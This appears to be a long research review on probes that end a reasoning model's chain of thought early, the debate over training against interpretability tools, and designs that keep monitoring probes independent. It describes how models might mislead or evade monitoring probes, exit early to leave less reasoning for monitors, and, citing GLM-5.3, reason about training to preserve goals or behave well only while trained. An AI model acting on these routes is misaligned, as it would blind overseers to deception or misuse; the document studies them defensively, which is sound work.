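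In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They showed a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1 calculated from the model's own activations along one direction. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

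The model's activations moved in the requested direction when it wrote a new sentence, and still moved, but much less, when the researchers supplied the sentence. The effect was generally larger in deeper layers and in larger models. Directions were easier to control if they had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small part of their activation space.

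*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objects that the task does not require access to activations. Anyone can see from the examples that label 1 goes with kind behaviour and write another kind sentence. Giving the model a sentence to use does not fully remove the problem, because its activations may still reflect the one it was about to write.

In one experiment, the model had to repeat one sentence 50 times. After each repetition it saw a score from 0 to 100, with no explanation of what the score measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. In some sessions a high probe output gave a high score, in others it gave a low score, and in a third group the scores were random. A model that controlled its activations would move the probe's output up in the first group and down in the second.

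On the sentiment data, at the middle layer, the probe's output rose in all three groups. A developer who saw only the first group could have wrongly concluded that the model was controlling its activations. Across four models, three datasets and five layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small, and those on the probe's output were less than half a standard deviation. Half of the 120 comparisons used the model's own judgment of the sentence when asked, rather than the probe's output. Only 8 of the 45 significant results came from the data on true and false statements, which are the closest to what a correctness probe reads.

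### Separating text from activations

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. They used 42 measures of a model's activations, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text, and rescaled each so that nearly all ordinary sentences scored within a 100-point range. The model had to raise or lower its score over a series of turns. They also ran comparison sessions with random scores to estimate how much of the change would have happened anyway.

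In the first experiment, each model wrote its own sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models had moved theirs by less than one point. The researchers then had one model write sentences and computed the scores from another model's activations. Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. Gemma and Qwen had probably learned which sentences earned high or low scores, which requires no special access to their own activations.

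In the second experiment, the sentence was the same at every turn. Seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, the gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and sessions with instructions to lower it was 1.8 points (Qwen3.5-27B), 1.1 points (Qwen3.6-27B) and 0.4 points (Gemma-4-31B). These effects are real but less than a tenth the size of the largest ones in the first experiment.

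Skill at this task does not seem to follow from skill at thinking about a named word, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.136 and 0.249 on Kowalski and colleagues' scale. Qwen3.5-9B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored above 0.4 on that scale but showed no control in Baldelli and colleagues' second experiment.

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes for six properties, including truthfulness and deceptiveness. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect, of about one point out of 100, and it came from raising the score. On average over the six probes, no model lowered its score when told to. Letting the models reason before each repetition made the results much noisier but did not produce a lasting effect. The models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

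### Detecting changes in activations

A model might need less feedback if it could observe its own activations directly. In another experiment, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the Claude models in regular use reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

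*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found modest detection rates in open models too. The models lacked this ability before they were trained as assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that open models can detect that something unusual has happened even when they cannot reliably identify it.

These experiments provide only weak evidence that a model could observe what an exit probe reads. They injected artificial vectors, whereas the difference between a correct answer and a wrong one arises in normal processing. A model that detects an anomaly without identifying it would also have little information about whether a probe's score had risen or fallen.

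### Reasoning about the effects of training

None of these results shows that a model would try to influence a probe without being asked. The best evidence on whether a model would have a motive to do so concerns a different behaviour, in which models reason about how training will change them.

In ordinary tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its responses might be used for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training. Their best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards.

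In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well only during training. They report that this reasoning occurs "occasionally", which is not a measure of how often it affects what the model does.

In these examples, the model reasoned about what to do, not about changing its activations to influence a probe. The examples still weaken the assumption that a model will take the training process into account only if somebody mentions it.

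### The three conditions in an exit system

An exit rule does not need to show the model the probe's score, so the model would lack the feedback that models had in the neurofeedback experiments. It could still learn about the rule from its instructions or training data, or might infer it from a marker that closes its reasoning unexpectedly. This information may not help much on its own, since Baldelli and colleagues found that explaining how a score was calculated rarely improved control when the sentence was fixed, and made it worse with the six probes.

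A shift of 0.01 would raise a probe's score from 0.84 to an exit threshold of 0.85, but would leave a score of 0.80 below it. In these experiments, models moved scores much further by choosing what to write. A deployed model also writes its own chain of thought, so if it did influence an exit probe, it would more likely do so through its text, where a developer could look for signs of it.

Ordinary changes in context can shift probe scores more than deliberate control by the model does. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiments, the six probes' scores on an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. If a probe starts ending the model's reasoning earlier or later in long conversations, a developer should consider this drift before suspecting deliberate control.

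A model would need a reason to influence when a probe stops its reasoning. A deployed model has no obvious reason to stop early, because it receives no reward for using fewer tokens. A model trying to answer a hard question correctly might have a reason to delay the exit, which would mainly waste computation. It would be more worrying if a model exited early to leave less reasoning for a monitor to read. A model that expected its shortened reasoning to become training data could have a reason to influence the exit in either direction. The observations of GLM-5.3 make this last case less far-fetched, but they involved no exit rule, and none of the experiments on activation control tested a probe that stops reasoning.

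## The dispute over using interpretability in training

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever let probes influence training. Some would rule it out because the model may learn to produce misleading probe readings. Others want experiments to find out when this happens. Most of these researchers are considering probes for deception or cheating, and some of their assumptions do not hold for a probe used only to stop reasoning.

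### The case for a ban

The argument for a ban goes back to *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 versions of a model are deceptive, and a detector catches 90 of them without any false alarms. If the developer discards those 90, the share of deceptive versions falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the detector misses all ten that remain, so it can't help find them.

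Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Under his rule, developers should train a model only on its output, never on how it produced that output or on what their inspection tools find. He was responding to OpenAI's experiments on obfuscated reasoning, described earlier, which the company also presented in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

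Mowshowitz considers indirect pressure harder to avoid than a direct penalty. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor detects, they may push the model towards loopholes it cannot detect. OpenAI also raised this possibility, but had found no evidence of it. If indirect pressure counts, even choosing between finished versions of a model by how many tokens they save puts some pressure on an exit probe.

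Taken literally, the rule forbids reinforcement learning in which a probe decides when the model stops reasoning, because the reward depends on a reading of the model's activations. The reason for the rule only partly applies here. Yudkowsky's two effects have counterparts, since the model may learn to reach correct answers sooner or may learn to look finished to the probe when it isn't. But nobody relies on an exit probe to catch misconduct, and developers can measure its mistakes directly on questions with known answers. They rarely have reliable labels for deception, so a deception detector can stop working without anyone noticing.

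Mowshowitz also considers training for efficiency a smaller danger. He says that training for a shorter chain of thought "doesn't obviously train obfuscation", although it leaves a monitor with less to read. He is discussing the cost of tokens in general, not exits triggered by a probe.

Cheating answers tended to settle early in Zhou and Tao's experiments. A reward for early exits could therefore favour cheating on such tasks if the tests failed to catch it, even if the exit probe remained accurate.

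### One round of selection or many

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a reply to Mowshowitz's rule, argues that the danger comes from repetition. In the example above, a single round of selection reduces the number of deceptive versions. But if the developer continues training for other abilities, and the kind of deception found in the ten survivors spreads to 100 versions, the detector will catch none of them.

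The post compares this with a robot that removes the angriest half of humanity, judged by activity in one brain region, whenever the population passes a million. Doing this once would make people less angry, but over many generations evolution would produce people whose anger arises in another region. The post concludes that developers may train on interpretability if they do no capability training during or after it and judge the model's safety by testing the version from before the interpretability training.

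Reinforcement learning with early exits enabled violates the first condition, because every update both improves the model's abilities and depends on the probe. Fine-tuning a model once on shortened reasoning at the end of training comes much closer to meeting it. The condition is less reassuring for long training runs, because a single reinforcement learning run already contains many rounds of selection.

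### Keeping interpretability as a test

Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on data they did not use to train it, because a model can do well on its training data without having learned the general pattern. In a footnote to his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes treating alignment the same way, with methods such as learning from human feedback as the training set and interpretability as the test set. Training a model on an interpretability tool's readings would destroy the tool's value as an independent check.

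Amodei adds that even a test nobody trains on loses some independence each time its result changes the training process. The loss is much slower than when training on the test directly, because each result reveals little. A reply on the blog of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, likewise favours using a detector's readings to choose between training methods, rather than training directly against the detector.

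One commenter on Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* regards keeping a held-out detector as the central idea behind the ban. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, they may only have taught the model to hide those signs, and they have no held-out detector left to check.

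Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he describes Anthropic's use of interpretability to assess its models as experimental. A later study by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) supports some of this doubt. They trained lie detectors on lies told by open models, but on unfamiliar kinds of cases the detectors barely did better than models that had only been given instructions. Even so, a weak test can be worth protecting if developers expect it to improve.

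The first premise of the held-out test argument is false for an exit probe. The probe predicts whether an answer is correct or settled, so losing it as an independent check matters little if nobody uses it to certify that the model is safe.

That condition can easily fail, because a probe that stops reasoning can also be useful for research. Boppana and colleagues used the same probes to trigger early exit and to identify performative reasoning. If a developer trained a model with those exits and then used the same probe to measure how much of its reasoning was performative, a low result could mean either that the model's reasoning had changed or that only the activations the probe reads had changed.

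Amodei's point about repeated use also applies to the other probes in the system. Suppose a developer trains a model with exits, runs a separate deception probe on it, and discards the model and retrains if the probe flags it. After enough attempts, the surviving version may be one whose deception the probe misses, even though the probe was never part of the reward.

### Every kind of training uses a proxy

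In response to the ban, Nanda argues that all training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers conventionally apply this pressure to behaviour but avoid applying it to the chain of thought. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why activations should be off limits when behaviour is not, and thinks experiments should determine how much damage training on them does. Activations might also help with goals that are hard to specify from behaviour, such as getting a model to do something for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching.

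His argument about when such training could work assumes that gradient descent finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The probe has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn.

With early exit, the incentive to mislead the probe depends on the question. If the model has already settled on an answer, it can stop reasoning and gains little by misleading the probe. On a hard question, learning to reason faster may be difficult, while it is easy to write a confident phrase that triggers the exit.

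Nanda also guesses that using probes only to improve capabilities would damage auditing less than using them to make a model safe. One of his examples is training a model to write code with fewer unnecessary error handlers. Exit probes, which aim at efficiency, probably belong in the same category, so this is the argument of his that most favours them. But he warns that preventing reward hacking, which serves both capability and safety, might damage the detection of deception in general.

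A commenter says developers already train on one kind of probe, the reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. A reward model is often a language model with a linear output on its last layer, so it is "basically just a probe". Developers have used reward models without any obvious harm to interpretability. However, a reward model normally reads its own activations, not those of the model in training, so it is more like a frozen reader than an exit probe attached to a changing model.

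### Fixed or retrained probes

Nanda worries more about retraining a probe while the model trains than about leaving it fixed. A model can escape a fixed probe by representing the same information differently, but the developer can probably train a new probe to find it afterwards. If the developer instead retrains the probe every 100 steps, each such change helps the model only briefly, and a lasting gain requires a representation that no probe of that kind can read. Nanda concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

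One commenter objected that this does not follow. If a model's representations shifted once and a new linear probe could still read them, the next shift may well be of the same kind, so the developer faces the same odds as before. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable". Mowshowitz expects training against a monitor to fail in much the same way whether or not the monitor changes.

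The experiments described earlier do not settle the dispute. Choi, Han, Xu and their colleagues all retrained correctness probes during reinforcement learning, and their models improved. But in Choi's and Xu's designs, a higher score did not consistently benefit the model, so it had little to gain from evading the probe.

The question matters for early exit because drift can make a probe's threshold wrong, which gives developers a practical reason to retrain the probe. If probes could then no longer detect correctness, developers could go back to forced answers, which would mainly require more computation. It would be more serious if the same training also made deception or misuse harder to detect.

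### Who has to show what

Some critics of Nanda's essay accept that the damage is an empirical question but expect companies to act before anyone has answered it. One commenter predicts that a company will use any profitable method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and calls this "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". As an example, the commenter says that Anthropic originally trained against the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had to publish a whole paper to argue that this causes obfuscation.

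Nanda thinks obfuscation would be easier to demonstrate than the other things critics would need to show. They would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks an important interpretability tool. In his view, probes for misuse are the only use of model internals that has proved important so far. One broken tool would not mean that all of them had failed, because non-linear probes might still work where linear ones do not.

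Nanda did not expect companies to adopt such training soon, since changing the software that trains their largest models would be a "massive pain". A commenter disagreed and estimated that the change would take a few days. Exit probes weaken Nanda's point, because a company that uses them already has software that reads activations while the model writes. The probes also save money immediately, whereas any harm to monitoring might take much longer to notice. The concern about the burden of proof therefore applies to exit probes, even though they target efficiency rather than misconduct.

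### Whether the reward can reshape what the probe reads

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like designs for AI, accepts the argument for a ban as it applies to language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that other designs could avoid the problem, using compassion as an example. A person can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to what the person sees. In effect, it reads the brain's model of the world, much as a probe reads activations.

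According to Byrnes, this does not teach people to stop believing that their friends suffer, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Prediction errors correct beliefs, while reward changes desires, so reward has no direct way to alter the beliefs it depends on. He calls the lack of such a separation in language models a "huge disanalogy".

Byrnes later corrected this account. Suppose a system can already form two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off a deception probe. If the system carried out the other plan by chance, the reward would make it more likely to do so again, even though reward would not create that plan by changing the system's beliefs. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could also earn some reward and lead step by step to one that avoids it better. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language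 model against a probe.

His premise holds for an exit system that trains only the component that decides when to stop. It also holds for a frozen reader, but the model can still come across wording that looks finished and learn to repeat it, which is the risk Byrnes's correction describes. The premise fails if the probe reads the model being trained.

According to another view, from July 2026, the danger depends on how well a model can hide a feature without harming its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards having that feature. On this view, a linear probe would be a poor safeguard against a model that resists shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

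Both conditions look different for early exit. A model needs some representation of whether its answer is settled in order to reason well, so it cannot just discard that information. But it can look finished by adding signs of a conclusion, without hiding anything. Doing so may barely impair its reasoning, as the arithmetic puzzles suggested when a structured style kept earning high probe scores for wrong answers. If the answer is reliably checked, though, the model gains only the saved tokens by doing this.

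### Goodfire's defence of intentional design

Goodfire, the company behind the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, wants to make interpretability a normal part of training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, gives the example of a model that learns from mathematical solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches it both the mathematics and the pirate speech. Goodfire's tools split the update into labelled components, and the company wants developers to be able to choose which ones the model learns.

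McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate component does not work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. He concludes that methods should not work against gradient descent. The example also suggests an objection to the whole approach, since training could move unwanted behaviour into components nobody has labelled or understood.

By McGrath's principle, an exit rule is safest when stopping early is also the best way for the model to earn reward. The rule works against gradient descent when the token penalty is so low that the model earns more reward by making its reasoning look unfinished, as in the earlier example.

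In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath says that when Goodfire trained its hallucination model for longer, the model became incoherent before it learned to mislead the probes. He does not treat this as proof that the method would still work at a larger scale. He would not yet use such methods on a frontier model, because they might ruin another company's plan to use interpretability as a test. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive.

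Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it had recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its contracts start in the seven figures. Balsam argues that the company also has a reason to be careful, because it sells guardrails that monitor models in use and would lose that product if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. This incentive is weaker for failures that customers can't see, which may include hidden deception. The company also withholds some results for commercial and safety reasons, which makes its claims harder for outsiders to check.

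McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set afterwards, so that the later test stays independent. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can use slower, more thorough tools for a final examination. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal thoroughly, and that both sets could fail together because they may share assumptions about how models represent information.

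An exit probe fits easily on the training side of this division. But the probes that detect misuse in a deployed model also have to use little compute, and they may be the same kind of simple classifier, reading activations from nearby layers. Thorough testing before release could show that the model is safe to deploy without showing that those probes still work.

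## Designs that keep monitoring probes apart from control and training

To keep early exit from weakening the monitoring probes, a developer can use an exit rule that doesn't read activations, or one that reads them with a separate probe that isn't used for monitoring. The developer can also leave the exit rule out of training and check the monitoring probes after every update. None of these measures blocks every kind of pressure on the monitoring probes, and most of the evidence for them comes from studies aimed at saving computation.

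### Stopping rules that use only the model's output

The confidence rule in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, known as DEER, relies on trial answers. When the model writes "Wait", the system replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a trial answer of n tokens, and the system averages the probability of the most likely token at each position:

C = (1/n) · Σ_t max_a p_t(a).

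If the highest probabilities for a three-token answer are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, C is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would end the reasoning. If C were below the threshold, the system would discard the trial answer and let the model continue.

On one problem about an infinite sum, DEER gave the right answer after 1,037 tokens, while full reasoning took more than 5,000. In the first version of the study, from April 2025, DEER shortened the reasoning of four models by an average of 31% to 43%, and accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. In a later version, with 11 models, the reductions were 19% to 80%.

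However, DEER's developers found that Qwen3 models were overconfident in their trial answers, so they also required the model to write the closing marker after its trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, and the marker alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid trial answers altogether. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system temporarily adds the closing marker and measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The measure is the entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. The system then updates a moving average M and a moving variance V:

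M ← (1 − α)·M + α·H, then V ← (1 − α)·V + α·(H − M)².

With α at about 0.2, V mostly reflects the last five checks. The reasoning ends when V falls below a threshold, which means that further text is no longer changing the model's uncertainty. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this saved 12% to 22% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one more token. The rule works poorly on questions the model cannot solve, because the entropy often never settles and the model reaches its token limit.

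A second, smaller model can also compute the entropy from the text. Wang and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop one with 70 billion, and a local model with 4 billion to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exit then depends only on what the main model writes, so, as with a frozen reader, drift in the main model's activations cannot change when it stops unless the drift changes the text. But the main model can still write text that looks finished to the smaller one.

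Questions that the model never solves use much of the computation. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that correct chains of thought on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. Their rule, CoDE-Stop, ends the reasoning if confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first checks. It also ends the reasoning if too many signs of trouble accumulate. After check k, the trouble score is

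D_k = Σ_{i≤k} w_i · v_i, where w_i = 1 + log(T_k / T_i).

Here T_i is the number of tokens at check i, and c_i is the confidence at that check. A check counts as bad (v_i = 1) when 2c_i − c_{i−1} is below 0.55, and otherwise v_i = 0. A fall in confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 gives 0.50 and counts as bad, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 gives 0.70 and does not. Early bad checks weigh more because early confidence separated right from wrong chains better than late confidence did. By the time a chain reaches 8,000 tokens, a bad check at 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 3.1.

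The table shows Hosseini and colleagues' comparison of the three rules, averaged over four tests of mathematics and science. The token counts include trial answers and other checks.

| Rule | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4% | 8,344 | 83.3% | 7,532 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,294 | 79.6% | 4,684 |
| Entropy rule | 73.6% | 6,777 | 78.5% | 6,293 |
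| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,960 | 78.1% | 4,287 |

CoDE-Stop made the reasoning 25% to 50% shorter across all four models tested. It used 19% to 43% fewer tokens in total, including those in the trial answers. With every model, it used fewer tokens than DEER but was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate. The entropy rule lowered accuracy by almost 5 points with both Qwen models, although Wang and colleagues had found no loss. Different models and thresholds may explain the disagreement.

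These savings overlap with those of the exit probes described earlier, although the tests differ. A developer may therefore lose little by not using activations to control reasoning length.

### The pressure that remains on outputs

If a developer trains the model with one of these rules switched on, training acts directly on the output probabilities that trigger an exit, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Combined with a token penalty, this could teach the model to become certain too soon. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence tends to rise during reasoning even when the final answer is wrong, so training could amplify that tendency.

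If CoDE-Stop's trouble score were used during training and cut off chains that would still have succeeded, a model could also earn more reward by keeping its confidence steady while it is unsure. This is an inference from the formula, since Hosseini and colleagues did not train models with their rule. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict its confidence in trial answers, which makes the signal itself a training target.

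Overconfidence is easier to detect than a broken deception probe, because a developer can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers. But the model computes its output probabilities from its last-layer activations, so training pressure on those probabilities could still disturb monitoring probes, especially those that read the last few layers.

### Separate probes, data and layers

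If the exit rule uses a probe, the developer can use a different probe for monitoring, with its own weights, training data and layer. A second probe needs almost no extra computation. The main extra work is labelling a second dataset, which the developer has to keep apart from the first.

Separate weights help if the two probes read different directions. Training the probes on separate data makes them less likely to learn the same accidental clue, such as the structured style that misled the probe for arithmetic puzzles. Separate layers may help too, since Wong and colleagues found no drift at a layer much earlier than the one their penalised probe read.

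However, the same model computes all these activations. Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, so information from one layer remains available in later ones. A single property can spread widely across layers. Choi and colleagues tested a probe that estimates how often Qwen3-4B will solve a question. At each of the 18 layers they tried, from layer 1 to layer 35, its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with the actual success rate.

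This result overstates how evenly the information is spread, because each version of the probe also received the model's average uncertainty about its tokens, which alone gave a correlation of 0.78. Still, if the property that an exit probe reads is present in most layers, putting the monitoring probe on a different layer gives limited protection.

Having the two probes read different text separates them further. The misuse probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read only the user's prompt, while an exit probe reads the model's reasoning. The model doesn't write the prompt, so it can't evade the misuse probe by changing the text, and only drift in its activations can mislead the probe. This separation doesn't work for deception or reward hacking, which a probe has to detect in the model's own responses.

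### Training with exits switched off

The simplest way to keep an exit probe out of training is to switch it on only afterwards. During training, the model writes complete chains of thought, and the probe cannot affect their reward. This removes the incentive to look finished or unfinished to the probe.

Training without early exits takes more computation. If exits would have saved half of the reasoning tokens, training without them uses twice as many. The model also gets no practice in answering from shortened reasoning, although Chen and colleagues' comparison is only weak evidence that such practice helps. Developers who want shorter reasoning can reward it without a probe, as in *S-GRPO*.

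The probe can still influence training if the developer trains on responses it shortened or uses it when choosing between finished versions of the model. The system can mark every record in which the probe ended reasoning early, so that the developer can leave it out of training. The developer can also choose a version by its results with full reasoning, then measure how much computation early exits save.

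The case for switching exits off rests on the mechanism, not on experiments. A probe that nobody runs during training cannot change a reward.

### Using a probe only as a baseline

A developer can also use a probe during training without rewarding the model for what it reads. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward to make the updates less noisy. Without a baseline, the expected update for one question is

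g = Σ_y π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y).

Here π(y) is the probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, and ∇ gives the rate of change with respect to each of the model's weights. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes g by

−b · Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y) = −b · Σ_y ∇π(y) = −b · ∇Σ_y π(y) = −b · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the rule that ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). The sum is then zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The proof requires b to be the same for every response y so that it can move outside the sum. The baseline may therefore depend on the question, or on anything else that is independent of the response.

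Suppose a model has one adjustable weight and gives a right and a wrong response with equal probability. Raising the weight raises the log-probability of the right response at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the wrong one at the same rate. With rewards of 1 and 0, the two responses produce updates of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 from each reward changes the updates to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and −0.6 × −0.5 = 0.3. The average is still 0.25, but the individual updates vary less.

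A probe that reads the response itself might score the right response 0.9 and the wrong one 0.2. With those scores as the baseline, the updates become 0.05 and 0.1, and their average falls to 0.075. Training then maximises the reward minus the probe's score, so it pushes the model to write responses that the probe scores low, which is the pressure the baseline was supposed to avoid.

Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, avoids this by taking each response's baseline from a second, independent response to the same question. Its linear probe uses activations from the question and the reasoning, together with the model's uncertainty.

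The probe's training also has to preserve this independence. Each response is labeled with the other response's reward, so the probe learns how often the model solves the question, not whether a particular response is right. The system computes both baselines before it updates the probe on these responses. Otherwise, the probe would already have been trained on the first response's reward as the label for the second, and that reward would affect the first response's baseline.

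In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, the full method averaged 50.1% accuracy on seven mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% when each response supplied its own baseline, which breaks the condition. Accuracy was 47.5% with a probe that read only the question, which meets the condition. In the main experiments on six kinds of task, POISE reached 58.1% with the same model, compared with 56.4% when the other response's actual reward served as the baseline.

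The proof does not cover every part of POISE. The training objective also divides each response's update by its length, written |y|. The change caused by the baseline is then

−b · Σ_y π(y) · (1/|y|) · ∇log π(y) = −b · ∇E[1/|y|],

which is generally not zero, because training can change how long the responses are. The size of the baseline can therefore influence response length. The objective also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and the proof ignores this too. But neither complication lets a response change its own baseline, so the model still has no direct incentive to mislead the probe.

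Choi and colleagues compared the probe's estimates every 40 steps with the success rate over eight new responses per question, and found that its accuracy held steady. But they refit the probe at every step, so a developer who uses this method still has to check any probe with fixed weights.

### Held-out probes and drift checks

A developer can find out whether the monitoring probes still work only by testing them, however the developer separates control from training. A held-out probe is a more independent check if nobody uses its score to train the model, control its reasoning length or choose between model versions. The probe loses some of that independence each time the developer acts on its result, as Amodei's argument implies.

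After each update, the developer should measure the drift in probe scores on a fixed set of labelled texts, along with the true and false positive rates at the old threshold. Even a small drift can change many classifications if many scores lie near the threshold.

These checks need little computation but many labels. With 200 bad cases, a true positive rate of 89% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a drop to 48%, as in one of Wong and colleagues' runs, but not to 86%. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 10,000 good cases. Some of the bad cases should come from outside the training run, since the drop in that run appeared only on separate examples.

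A fixed set of texts cannot reveal text-level evasion, because the new model may write things that the set does not contain, so the developer also needs to label responses from the new model.

If a probe fails the check, repairing it may not take much data. McKenzie and colleagues improved probes trained on synthetic conversations by adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. That experiment changed the kind of text but not the model, so a new model version might require more examples.

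### Running a random share of requests in full

Early exit removes text that a monitor could have read and corrections that the model might have made. The system can estimate this loss by letting the model finish its reasoning on a random share of requests. If early exit saves a share s of the tokens and the system runs a share q of requests in full, the overall saving is s · (1 − q). When s is 50%, running 1% of requests in full reduces the saving to 49.5%, and running 5% reduces it to 47.5%.

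The system should choose these requests at random before the reasoning starts. If it chose them by the probe's score, the sample could miss the cases where the probe is wrong. On these requests, the system still runs the probe and records where the probe would have stopped the model. The developer can later force an answer at that point and compare that answer with the model's final one.

With a million requests, a 1% sample contains 10,000 complete chains of thought. If early exits change 2% of answers, about 200 will differ, and the developer can estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 requests, the sample contains 100 chains and about two changed answers, too few to detect a doubling of the rate. A smaller service would need to run a larger share of requests in full or collect data for longer.

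Full-length sampling is useful for measuring common losses, but rare misconduct is much harder to measure this way. If one chain in 10,000 contains a sign of deception that appears only after the exit point, a sample of 10,000 chains has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Sampling therefore cannot replace a monitor that runs on every request.

A text monitor can also read the complete chains in the sample, and the developer can use them to retrain the exit probe on reasoning that it did not cut short. They are safer for training the next version of the model, because the exit probe did not influence them. However, users whose requests are in the sample have to wait longer for their answers.

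Dong and colleagues recommended a similar check with labelled requests, but no published study appears to have tested it with an exit probe. The calculations above rely only on random sampling, so they should hold for any exit rule.

### Cascades and the probes in Gemini

Developers already use probes to save computation in safety monitoring. In a cascade, a probe screens every request and flags some for a second monitor, usually a language model, that uses more computation than the probe.

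McKenzie and colleagues rank all requests by the probe's score and send those closest to the median to a language model. If the language model can examine 10% of requests, it receives those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The system then averages the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this combination worked better than either monitor alone. It helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

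The median rule suits the test data because half of those conversations were high-stakes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median score would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would mostly review cases that are probably harmless. A deployed system would need to select conversations by their score instead of their rank.

Kramár and colleagues' system clears a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the cases in between. The weighted error rate was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. A version of the system that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower weighted error rate than either. Another version did better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

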